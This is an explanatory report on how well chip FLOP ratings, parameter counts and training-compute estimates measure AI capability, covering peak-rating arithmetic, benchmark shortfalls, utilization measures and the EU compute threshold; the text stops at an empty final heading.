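# How reliable quoted FLOPs and parameter counts are as measures of AI capability

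## What the quoted numbers mean and where they are used

Public descriptions of an AI system's size usually give one of three figures. Chipmakers quote the peak speed of their hardware, developers quote the number of parameters in their models, and developers or outside researchers quote training compute, the total arithmetic used to produce a model. None of these figures measures capability, meaning how well a model does the tasks people give it. Laws, forecasts and product comparisons still treat them as signs of capability, partly because they are much easier to get than measurements of capability itself.

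A chipmaker can calculate a chip's peak speed before shipping it. NVIDIA (2022), for example, announced its H100 data-centre chip with a full table of ratings marked as preliminary. Anyone who has a model's code can load it and count the parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, includes this method on its methods page, *Estimation*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and that a company renting out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. A capability test, by contrast, needs a finished model, access to it, and some agreement about which tasks matter.

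A language model is a large collection of learned numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the model predicts one token after another, often trillions of them, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in matrices. Each such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The plural, FLOPs, is a count of operations. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. Much of the industry's own material uses the spelling "FLOPS" for both the count and the rate. Heim and Koessler give the example of one NVIDIA A100, an older chip rated at 312 TFLOP/s, which executes 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs if it runs at that speed for a week.

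### Peak ratings

The peak rating on a chip's specification sheet is calculated by multiplication, without running a program. The H100 has 528 tensor cores, which are units built for matrix arithmetic. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, each core can complete 1,024 FLOPs per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 989 TFLOP/s.

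The H100's product page lists a BF16 figure of 1,979 TFLOP/s, about twice 989. The figure has an asterisk, and the footnote on the NVIDIA datasheet reads "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." The higher figure assumes that two of every four numbers in a matrix are zeros. The chip can skip those and finish in half the time, but it does no extra arithmetic. Ratings that include this assumption are called sparse, as opposed to dense. Developers who report on their own training runs tend to use the dense rating in their calculations.

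The number format, or precision, matters just as much. Fewer bits per number mean more operations per second, and the 8-bit format FP8 doubles the H100's throughput over BF16. Its dense FP8 rating is therefore 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same as its sparse BF16 rating. Its sparse FP8 rating is 3,958 TFLOP/s. In the 64-bit format that scientists use for simulations, the chip's ordinary cores are rated at 34 TFLOP/s. Correct ratings for the same chip can therefore differ more than a hundredfold, and a figure of 1,979 TFLOP/s quoted without the format or sparsity could be either dense FP8 or sparse BF16. Qualcomm (2025), which makes processors for phones and laptops, concedes that the equivalent figure in its own market can mislead buyers who do not know whether it is dense or sparse.

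### Parameters, tokens and the factor of six

In a dense model, every token passes through every parameter, so a single count describes both how much the model stores and how much arithmetic it does per token. ("Dense" has a different meaning in chip ratings.) A mixture-of-experts model needs two counts because it sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Total parameters are all those the model stores, while active parameters are those it uses for a given token, which can be a small fraction of the total. Adding experts raises the total but leaves the arithmetic per token almost unchanged.

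Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the rule that connects parameters to training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the 6 step by step. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter is multiplied by one incoming number and the result is added to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the model, takes another 4 because it needs two matrix products of the same size. One gives the change in error for each parameter, which is used to adjust that parameter. The other gives the change in error for each of the layer's inputs, which is used to correct the layer before. The backward pass typically takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, but Epoch AI's *Backward-forward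 FLOP ratio* lists exceptions, such as a ratio of one to one in a network's first layer, where no earlier layer needs the second product.

For a dense model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 9 × 10^24 FLOPs. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion total parameters, of which 100 billion are active, takes about the same compute to train on the same text. Using its total parameter count in the rule would give a figure ten times too high. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) avoids this error by defining the parameter term as active parameters.

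The rule omits the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another in the attention step, which grows with the length of the text rather than with the parameter count. For a typical design, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the ratio of omitted to counted arithmetic at the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). At a width of 8,192 and a length of 8,192 tokens, the ratio is one eighth, and it reaches one only at about 65,000 tokens. The omission is tolerable for most purposes. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model generates attempts and learns from their scores, departs further from the rule. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts a forward pass to generate the text, another to evaluate it with a reference model, and the usual training computation, for a total of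 10 FLOPs per parameter per token.

### Utilization

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak rating, and their utilization, which is the fraction of the peak they achieved. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models.

Utilization has several definitions. The usual one in training is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which Google introduced in 2022. It is the number of tokens processed per second times the FLOPs the model needs in principle for each token, divided by the combined peak rating of the chips. An older measure, hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated work. As NVIDIA (2026) explains, HFU can therefore rise without the training going any faster. The backward pass needs intermediate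 results from the forward pass, and storing all of them can be impractical; *How To Scale Your Model* calculates 84 terabytes for one plausible configuration. So developers often discard many of these results and recompute them later. A run that repeats its whole forward pass executes 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6, which makes its HFU a third higher than its MFU. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out, so MFU is the right figure for its formula. The "GPU utilization" on a monitoring screen is a different measure. It can stay high while chips wait for data, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes, so using it would inflate the result.

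Even a stated MFU depends on which operations are counted and which hardware rating they are measured against. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually explicit about these choices. It counts 6 FLOPs per active parameter, omits attention (about 2% of the total) and recomputation, and divides by the dense BF16 rating. On that basis, pretraining reached 21% in steady running, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Dividing by a sparse rating instead would halve both values without any change to the run. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes attention, so its percentages are not quite comparable with Beam's.

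### From rating to capability

These definitions form a chain:

peak rating → achieved throughput → training compute → pretraining loss → capability

Each step in converting one quoted figure to another can introduce an error. Achieved throughput, the FLOP/s that a chip or cluster delivers on a real task, falls short of the peak because chips wait for memory, for the network and for each other, and because some operations take time but add few FLOPs. NVIDIA cites a study of BERT, an early language model, in which matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the FLOPs but only 61% of the running time. Calculating training compute from throughput requires knowing how many chips ran and for how long, and deciding which runs to include. Training compute can also be estimated from parameter counts using the factor-of-six rule, but those counts introduce their own errors.

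Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later stages of training, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as a power law when compute grows, provided that the developer uses the compute well and has enough data. The relation also assumes fixed methods. If algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that less compute is needed for the same performance, an old curve no longer fits new models. The link between loss and capability is weaker than the link between compute and loss. Heim and Koessler say only that loss and capability tend to improve together, and they call compute a "crude proxy" for capability even though they recommend it to regulators.

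Whether a quoted number is accurate is a separate question from whether an accurate number would indicate much about capability. The first question belongs to the left half of the chain and the second to the right half, and their answers can differ. A developer may publish an exactly correct parameter count that is a poor guide to what the model can do. Or compute might track capability closely across models in general, while the estimate for one particular model is off by a factor of ten and so is useless for judging that model.

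Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs faces extra duties.

| Rating used | Utilization | Training compute (FLOPs) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 989 TFLOP/s | 100% | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Dense, 989 TFLOP/s | 50% | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Dense, 989 TFLOP/s | 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
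| Sparse, 1,979 TFLOP/s | 100% | 5.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Sparse, 1,979 TFLOP/s | 35% | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

Every row assumes the same chips running for the same month. The bottom row is probably the most tempting mistake, since it combines a sensible utilization with the rating printed on the product page. With the dense rating, the run crosses the threshold at a utilization of 39%, within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI considers typical of large training runs. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%. The Commission also asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30%, and a 30% margin around 9.0 × 10^24 runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the exact dates could not tell whether this model crossed the threshold.

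If the highest and lowest rows both described real training runs, the larger run would use 5.7 times as much compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 for efficiently allocated compute, its loss should be about 8% lower. This percentage is only a rough guide, because their fit comes from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than anything such a cluster would train today. Still, it shows that a discrepancy large enough to settle a legal question can correspond to a modest change in predicted loss. Whether the change in what the model can do is also modest is a question for the last arrow.

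### Where the figures do their work

The most formal use is legal. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs has "high-impact capabilities", though its provider can contest this with evidence about the model itself, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Forecasters plot progress against training compute and ask how far compute can grow; Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, for instance, examines what might constrain runs beyond 10^28 FLOPs. Buyers compare chips by their rated speed. Around 2020, VentureBeat's *As AI chips improve, is TOPS the best way to measure their power?* compared Apple's 11 trillion operations per second for a tablet chip with Qualcomm's 15 trillion for a phone chip, and questioned how useful the comparison was. Parameter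 counts serve as shorthand for comparing models, and NVIDIA markets hardware for "trillion-parameter language models". Export controls rely on chip ratings. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of certain chips bound for China if their "total processing performance", a score that combines rated speed with the bit length of the number format, is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is also under a limit. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips and confirm the maker's specifications before export.

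## Bench tests of chip speed ratings

The simplest way to check a peak rating is to time one chip multiplying large matrices. This test favours the chip because it is almost pure arithmetic, needs no network, and is the work tensor cores are designed for. A chip that falls short here is unlikely to do better in a cluster. In independent tests in 2024, NVIDIA's H100 reached about 73% of its dense BF16 rating. AMD's competing MI300X has a rating about a third higher, but it reached about 47% of that rating and was slower than the H100.

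### How makers calculate a rating

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, give the general formula behind the H100's 989 TFLOP/s:

peak rating = processor blocks × FLOPs per block per cycle × maximum clock speed

The H100 has 132 of these blocks with four tensor cores each, so a block completes 4,096 FLOPs per cycle. Most of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz, but its tensor cores reach only 1,830 MHz in BF16 and the other short formats. Using 1,980 MHz in the formula gives 1,071 TFLOP/s, which is 8% too high.

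AMD's ratings follow the same arithmetic. The MI300X has 304 compute units and a top clock of 2,100 MHz. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) lists 2,048 FLOPs per unit per cycle for this design at 16-bit precision. Multiplying these gives 1,307.4 TFLOP/s, exactly the rating on AMD's product page. In a footnote there, AMD describes the number as the result of "measurements conducted by AMD Performance Labs" but also labels it "peak theoretical". One of the footnotes for the later MI325X has "calculations" instead of "measurements". The MI325X can draw 1,000 watts, compared with 750 for the MI300X, but the two have the same rating because the formula doesn't include power.

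A chip would reach its rating only if every tensor core started new work on every cycle, at the top clock speed, with no wasted operations and with its data always ready. Whether the data is ready depends partly on the size of the matrices. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes 2N³ FLOPs. In BF16 each number occupies 2 bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6N² bytes, which allows at most N/3 FLOPs per byte. An H100 can in principle do 989 trillion FLOPs and move 3.35 trillion bytes in a second, a ratio of 295, so memory bandwidth limits its speed when N is below about 900.

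The matrices in large models are much larger than that during training. But when a model writes text for a single user, it performs only 2 FLOPs for each 2-byte parameter it reads from memory, so memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 3.35 TFLOP/s, or about 0.3% of its rating.

### Timed matrix multiplications

Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, spent five months testing these chips for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They timed matrix multiplications in four shapes from Meta's training of Llama 70B, the largest being a 16,384 × 7,168 matrix times a 7,168 × 8,192 one, and added a standard test with 8,192 in every dimension. They filled the matrices with random numbers, cleared the chip's cache between runs and took the median time. They objected that another benchmark, which had put the MI300X close to the H100, left data in the cache and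 reported the fastest run.

Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran tested two other AMD chips. The MI300A, which powers the El Capitan supercomputer, combines a smaller version of the MI300X's design with ordinary processor cores. The MI250X belongs to the previous generation. They used square matrices from 1,024 to 16,384 on a side. For each size, they tried every kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on the chip) in AMD's main library and kept the fastest.

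| Chip | Precision | Dense rating (TFLOP/s) | Achieved (TFLOP/s) | Share of rating | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | BF16 | 989 | about 720 | 73% | Patel and colleagues |
| MI300X | BF16 | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% | Patel and colleagues |
| MI300A | BF16 | 981 | 590 | 60% | Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran |
| MI250X | BF16 | 383 | 287 | 75% | Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran |
| H100 | FP8 | 1,979 | about 1,280 | 65% | Patel and colleagues |
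| MI300X | FP8 | 2,615 | about 990 | 38% | Patel and colleagues |
| MI300A | FP8 | 1,961 | 1,080 | 55% | Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran |

All three chips that support FP8 reach a smaller share of their rated speed in FP8 than in BF16. Pedersen and colleagues saw the same pattern on the GB200, which uses NVIDIA's next generation of chips. According to its ratings, the GB200 should be 2 times as fast in BF16 as in TF32, a longer format, 4 times as fast in FP8 and 8 times as fast in FP4. At matrix sizes of 4,096 and above, they measured speedups of 1.78, 3.27 and 6.10. Part of the loss comes from handling the scaling factors that go with very short numbers. On the newer B300, *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports FP4 multiplications at 48% of the rating for matrices of 8,192 and 52% for 16,384.

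The shortfall is much smaller outside the matrix units. Chips and Cheese's *Sizing up MI300A's GPU* reports 113.2 TFLOP/s on the MI300A in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is 92% of AMD's rating of 122.6.

### AMD's measured figures and the 45% result

AMD publishes measured speeds alongside its ratings. *Posts by Ben Sander*, an index of articles on AMD's developer blog, distinguishes two such measures from peak FLOPs. "Max-achievable FLOPs", from February 2025, is the highest throughput a chip can sustain at any of the matrix sizes AMD tries. AMD reported it for the MI300X and the MI325X in FP16, BF16 and FP8, with the median clock speed in each case. "Typical attained FLOPs", from October 2026, is the sustained throughput across a set of multiplications fixed before the test and weighted by the number of FLOPs in each.

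With max-achievable FLOPs, AMD can search for the matrix size that suits a chip best, so the result is still a measured maximum. The newer measure rules out that search because AMD chooses the multiplications before testing. This is closer to what Patel and colleagues did with Llama's matrix shapes, though AMD still decides which multiplications count as representative.

In *AMD MI300X GPU Performance Analysis*, Ambati and Diep (2025) found a much larger gap between AMD's chip and NVIDIA's than Patel and colleagues did. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Amd MI300X GPU Performance Analysis Demonstrates High-Performance for Large Language Models*, the MI300X averaged 45% of its peak across three formats, while the H100 and B200 sustained "up to 93%". These figures compare an average for AMD's chip with a maximum for NVIDIA's. The MI300X's maximum was about 50%, at matrix sizes of 4,096 and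 above, and AMD's max-achievable method would have produced a figure close to that.

The gap between 50% and 93% is still very wide. The 50% for AMD's chip fits the 47% that Patel and colleagues found, but the 93% for NVIDIA's is hard to reconcile with their 73%. Some of the difference may come from the hardware, since Quantum Zeitgeist describes an H100 with 94 GB of memory and Patel and colleagues describe one with 80 GB. Quantum Zeitgeist also makes at least one error, giving the MI300X's memory speed as 8 TB/s when AMD's theoretical maximum is 5.3 TB/s. The 93% is therefore weak evidence of what an H100 can sustain, and measurements of the H100's clock speed make it look even weaker.

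### Power, heat and the clock

Every FLOP uses energy, and so does every byte that moves across the chip. If a chip at its top speed would draw more than its power limit, it lowers its clock and voltage until the draw fits. From then on its speed depends on how much energy the work needs. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, put it as a simple approximation:

running time ≈ energy the task uses ÷ power limit

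The H100 has a power limit of 700 watts. If it draws all of that while delivering 720 TFLOP/s, it uses 0.97 trillionths of a joule per FLOP. To reach 989 TFLOP/s on the same power, it could use only 0.71 trillionths of a joule per FLOP, or 27% less.

Pedersen and colleagues recorded the clock directly while an H100 multiplied BF16 matrices of size 16,384. It ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, well below the 1,830 MHz used in the chip's rating. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) lists the H100's base frequency as 1,665 MHz, which is also above that average. At 1,352 MHz, the formula gives 731 TFLOP/s, very close to the 720 that Patel and colleagues measured. The machines were different, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the lower clock accounts for nearly all of the H100's shortfall in large multiplications. A chip running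 at 74% of the clock used in its rating cannot deliver 93% of that rating, so anyone who gets 93% from an H100 has probably run a short test or one that draws unusually little power.

Chips can reach their top clock speeds, but rarely during large matrix multiplications. *Portable Acceleration of Learning With Errors KEMs for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) describes a cryptography program that drew only about 160 watts on NVIDIA's GH200 and 300 on the MI300X. The GH200 ran at 1,980 MHz throughout, and the MI300X stayed close to 2,100 MHz.

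Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran isolated the effect of clock speed on the MI300A's performance. They wrote a loop of bare matrix instructions that kept all its data in the chip's registers, so memory could not slow it. The best FP16 version reached 822 TFLOP/s, against a rating of 981. When they corrected for the clock speed the chip had actually run at, the result matched the rating to within 0.02%. AMD's count of operations per cycle is therefore right, and the 16% shortfall is due entirely to the lower clock speed. A full matrix multiplication using AMD's library reached only 565 TFLOP/s. The library and data movement caused the further loss, probably along with an even lower clock speed, because moving data also uses power.

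Ambati and Diep's results allow a similar split between clock and software losses for the MI300X. Quantum Zeitgeist gives the chip's "software efficiency" as 80–85%, and Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran explain that Ambati and Diep corrected their results for the measured clock. If the chip reached 45–50% of its rated speed overall and 80–85% of the speed its clock allowed, the clock must have run at 53–63% of its maximum, or about 1,100 to 1,300 MHz. On these numbers, the MI300X lost more speed to its clock than to its software, whereas Patel and colleagues mostly blamed AMD's software.

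The two explanations overlap, because software also affects how much power a chip needs. NVIDIA's best kernels already keep the tensor cores busy for about 95% of cycles on large multiplications, but a kernel that uses less energy can still be faster. Liu and colleagues wrote one for the B200 that took 0.6% more cycles than NVIDIA's best but moved less data and used 5.6% less energy. The clock rate rose, and the multiplication finished 5.2% faster.

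### Padding, software, input data and individual chips

A kernel computes a result matrix in rectangular tiles of fixed size. If the matrix does not divide evenly into tiles, the kernel fills the leftover space with zeros and multiplies those as well. One of NVIDIA's kernels uses tiles of 256 × 160. A 4,096 × 4,096 result needs 16 tiles in one direction and 25.6 in the other, which rounds up to 26 and adds 1.6% to the work. A 300 × 300 result would need two tiles each way, covering 512 × 320, and the chip would do 82% more work than necessary. (NVIDIA's library would probably choose smaller tiles in that case.) Some kernels also group tiles into clusters, so the number of tiles must round up to fill whole clusters.

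Pedersen and colleagues measured the waste from padding on the H100 and GB200. For matrices of at least 4,096 whose sizes were multiples of 128, it averaged 2–3% and never exceeded about 9%. With sizes that were not multiples of 128, the average rose to about 5%. Below 512 the waste could exceed 50%, but large models rarely use matrices that small. Padding therefore explains little of the gap in training, though it can badly distort a carelessly designed benchmark.

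The choice of software can matter far more. In 64-bit arithmetic, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran got 69.4 TFLOP/s from the MI300A with one AMD library and 16.3 with another. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* reports that the B300 reached less than a third of its FP4 rating with one set of NVIDIA's kernels and about half with another. Patel and colleagues found that two PyTorch commands for the same multiplication ran at different speeds on the MI300X because one still called the slower of AMD's two libraries. AMD fixed this after they reported it. Even so, their 620 TFLOP/s required a software package that an AMD engineer had assembled by hand, which took about five hours to build, whereas the H100 reached its measured speed with the standard release.

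The numbers inside the matrices also affect speed. A circuit uses much of its energy when bits switch between 0 and 1, so a chip draws less power multiplying matrices of zeros than random ones and can keep a higher clock speed. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that input values changed the throughput of AMD's chips, so they used the same random values for every peak they reported. Patel and colleagues drew their input values from a normal distribution because it comes closest to the values in real networks.

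Two chips of the same model can also differ in speed. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that library throughput differed by up to 4.0% between two MI300As and by up to 6.7% between the two halves of a single MI250X. They treated anything smaller as noise. Two chips are too few to show how wide the spread would be across thousands, but Liu and colleagues also observe that different GPUs settle at different clock speeds under a power limit. If a benchmark puts one chip model 3% ahead of another, the gap may come only from which individual chips were tested.

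### Ratings that double

Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran also tested how much of the twofold speedup in sparse ratings users get. The MI300A's highest rating, 3,922 TFLOP/s, is for sparse FP8, but AMD's library for sparse multiplication returned an error when they asked for FP8, so programmers who rely on the library cannot use that mode. In the formats that worked, sparse multiplication ran at most about 1.1 times as fast as dense multiplication, rising to 1.39 times when eight streams of work shared the chip. The rating also leaves out the time it takes to delete half of a matrix's numbers and compress the rest before the multiplication starts.

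Some publications confuse dense ratings with sparse ones, which are twice as high. CodeSOTA's *MI300X. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026) lists the MI300X's sparse FP16 rating of 2,615 TFLOP/s as dense. A buyer who compared it with the H100's dense rating of 989 would expect the MI300X to be 2.6 times as fast, but Patel and colleagues measured it as 14% slower. *The Role of High-Performance GPU Resources in Large Language Model Based Radiology* (2025) lists the dense rating of NVIDIA's A100, 312 TFLOP/s, as sparse. It also gives a sparse speed for the MI250X, which according to AMD does not support sparsity.

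FP8 also doubles the rating, and more of this gain appears in tests. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found that single multiplications on the MI300A ran 1.16 to 2.02 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16. But when they ran a whole layer of the language model Llama 3.1 8B in plain PyTorch, FP8 was 14% slower than FP16. The software had to convert numbers to FP8 in a separate step, which took longer than the time saved by faster multiplication. Better software can merge the two steps, but a developer who switched to FP8 because of the rating could easily end up with a slower model.

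### Equal FLOPs, unequal times

A FLOP count can mislead even when the chip and precision stay the same. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) replicated an older study by Asperti and colleagues on convolutional networks, which process images. Each convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image. Its FLOPs are 2 × grid area × image area × input channels × output channels, so an experimenter can increase one factor and reduce another while keeping the total constant. In one experiment, the side of the grid grew from 1 to 30 while the image shrank to keep the FLOPs constant.

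The versions took different amounts of time to run despite using the same number of FLOPs, so FLOPs alone did not determine running time. This was true on both the laptop chip of the original study and the much faster RTX 4090 of the replication. A graphics chip can work on many positions in an image at once, but the work inside a larger grid is harder to spread out.

Asperti and colleagues had proposed a correction they called α-FLOPs:

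time = α × FLOPs, where α = ((S₀ + β(S − S₀)) / S)^γ

S is the number of positions in the image, and S₀ is a constant that equals 1 for the smallest grid. The experimenter fits β and γ to measurements. Barba Roque and Cruz started their fit with β at 0.01 and γ at 0.8. With those values, α falls from 1 for a single position towards 0.025 for a large image, so a FLOP in the large image takes about a fortieth of the time it takes in a single-position image.

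The α-FLOPs correction did not predict running times well on the newer chip. Barba Roque and Cruz ran each configuration 2,000 times and found that the average times jumped and oscillated as the layers grew, while the formula gave a smooth curve that was generally too low. They also found an unexplained multiplier of 0.0375 in the original study's code. They timed the layers, so their results are only indirect evidence about energy use. Most of a language model's FLOPs go to large matrix multiplications, where time tracks FLOPs more closely than it did in these tests. But the failure of α-FLOPs shows that a correction fitted on one chip may not work on the next.

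### Whether the ratings keep chips in order

Makers can reply that a peak is an upper limit and that they never offered it as a forecast. AMD warns in footnotes that actual performance may vary, and *System Speed-of-Light*, a guide to AMD's measuring software, says that maximums computed at the top clock "may not be realistic for all workloads". The reply is correct as far as it goes, since none of the tests above exceeded a dense rating.

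Chips reached between 47% and 75% of their rated speed in the BF16 tests, so ratings alone can put them in the wrong order. A chip with a higher rating can be slower if its lead is smaller than the ratio between the two chips' shares, which could be as high as about 1.6 (75 divided by 47). A rating lead of less than 1.6 to 1 is therefore weak evidence without a test. The MI300X is rated 1.32 times as fast as the H100, but that lead disappeared in testing. The MI300A is rated 2.56 times as fast as the MI250X, and in Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's tests it was still 2.06 times as fast, about a fifth less than the ratings implied.

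Results are similar for complete models. Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts first Instinct MI300X MLPerf benchmark results* reports that, in a standard industry test of text generation with Llama 2 70B, a machine with eight MI300Xs produced 23,512 tokens per second and one with eight H100s produced 24,323. Which chip is faster can also depend on the kind of arithmetic. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* reports that the MI300X is considerably faster than both the H100 and the newer B200 in most operations that do not use the matrix units.

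Measured rankings also go out of date. Patel and colleagues trained models on single machines with several versions of AMD's software. The MI300X lost to the H100 every time with the public release, but with a development version from December 2024 it won on Llama 3 8B and a cut-down Llama 3 70B. In 2026 Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran reached 60% of the BF16 rating on the MI300A, which has the same type of compute unit as the MI300X and a similar power limit per unit. If the MI300X can now reach the same percentage, it delivers about 785 TFLOP/s, more than the H100 did in 2024. Yet *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the MI300X's practical speed as 620 TFLOP/s.

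## How much of the rated speed working clusters deliver

Working clusters deliver a much smaller share of their chips' rated speed than the roughly 73% that a single H100 reached in bench tests. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found that training jobs on several of the company's large clusters averaged an MFU of about 20% over two weeks. Companies and reporters have given figures of roughly 30–46% for well-tuned runs. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 30 days, an MFU of 20% gives 5.1 × 10^24 FLOPs and 46% gives 1.2 × 10^25, and only the higher total exceeds the EU's threshold.

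### Where the time goes

Training software splits each batch of text, and often the model too, across all the chips. The chips exchange results many times in every step, and an exchange finishes only when the slowest chip does. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trouble with these exchanges when it tried to join three sites into one training cluster. According to Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, two of the sites were more than ten miles from the first, Colossus 1, and the distance added delay. Colossus 1 also held several generations of NVIDIA chips, so the faster chips had to wait for the slower ones. Its owner, SpaceX, leased the site to Anthropic instead, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that the mixture of chips may have been a key reason.

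Mixture-of-experts models need even more communication because their experts sit on different chips. At every expert layer, in both the forward and backward passes, the cluster must send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. NVIDIA explains that these models also do less arithmetic per token, which leaves less computing time to overlap with the communication. Better scheduling recovers some of the lost speed. NVIDIA's Generalized Tensor Parallelism plans the transfers for each matrix multiplication separately, so that data can move while the chip works on something else. On 256 to 1,024 chips, it trained models 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as an older method, according to the Russian-language article *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026).

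Memory-bound steps take time but add almost no FLOPs. In the BERT study mentioned earlier, matrix multiplication took only 61% of the running time. If an H100 multiplied at 73% of its rated speed for 61% of the time, its utilization would be 45% even without network delays. BERT is a small, old model, and newer software merges many of the memory-bound steps, so 45% is not an upper limit, but it may help explain why developers find it hard to get far past 40%.

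Failures are frequent at this scale. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, cites a Meta training run on 16,384 GPUs that had 419 component failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. After a failure, the cluster reloads the last saved copy of the model and repeats the work done since. A run that saved once an hour would lose half an hour of work per failure on average, or 16% of the 54 days at Meta's failure rate. Saving more often reduces this loss, but each save also takes time. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour.

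Jobs can also wait to start, for example while NVIDIA's machines download the software they need. Even careful operators lose speed because of their settings. NVIDIA routinely finds that its partners' clusters train 8–12% slower than its own reference system with identical hardware, usually because several settings each slow training by a few percent.

Reinforcement learning lowers utilization further because the model has to generate attempts, called rollouts, before it can learn from them. NVIDIA (2026) describes text generation as the process that drives this kind of training. Memory speed limits how fast a chip generates text, although generating many attempts together lets each read of the parameters serve all of them. Suppose a cluster spends 60% of its time generating text at 3% utilization and 40% training at 40% utilization. Its average utilization is then about 18%, even though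 40% is good for training.

Developers can overlap generation and training. In an industry benchmark, Google generated code and trained on it at the same time, using 640 of its own chips, and the training chips waited less than 3% of the time. But a chip that isn't waiting may still run far below its rated speed, and the 3% figure excludes the chips that generated the code.

### Counting busy cycles

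MFU is only partly a measurement, because its FLOP count comes from a formula that someone has to write for each kind of model. Only about 20% of the workloads in Pedersen and colleagues' review had a reported MFU.

Their alternative takes two readings from the chip itself. They called the result overall FLOP utilization (OFU), and NVIDIA renamed it tensor FLOP utilization (TFU) in a post of December 2026:

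TFU = share of cycles in which the tensor cores are busy × (current clock ÷ maximum clock)

Tensor cores can do a fixed number of operations per cycle, so the share of cycles in which they are busy approximates the fraction of peak operations per cycle that they achieve. Multiplying that share by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum gives the approximate fraction of peak operations per second. An H100 running at 1,500 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz, with its tensor cores busy in 40% of cycles, reaches an estimated 33% of its peak speed.

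The hardware averages the busy share over each interval but reports the clock only as a momentary reading, and the clock can swing by hundreds of megahertz several times a second. To measure the resulting error, Pedersen and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on a GB200 for 50 minutes. With one reading every 30 seconds, the error was at most about 0.2 percentage points. In a separate test of 500 randomly sized multiplications in each format on the H100 and GB200, the estimates differed from the true utilization by 0.6 to 3.5 points on average, depending on the chip and format, mostly because the counters include padding.

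The method needs no knowledge of the model or its number formats, but it counts every operation, including any the model didn't require. Pedersen and colleagues describe an image and video generation model for which the software reported an MFU of 26%, while the counters gave 34%. The software had not counted the recomputation of forward-pass results that the chips had discarded, and including it raised the software's figure to 33%. MFU excludes recomputation, so 26% was the correct MFU and the right figure for the European Commission's formula, although Pedersen and colleagues treat the omission as an error. The counters were measuring something closer to HFU.

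### How well the counters agree with the software

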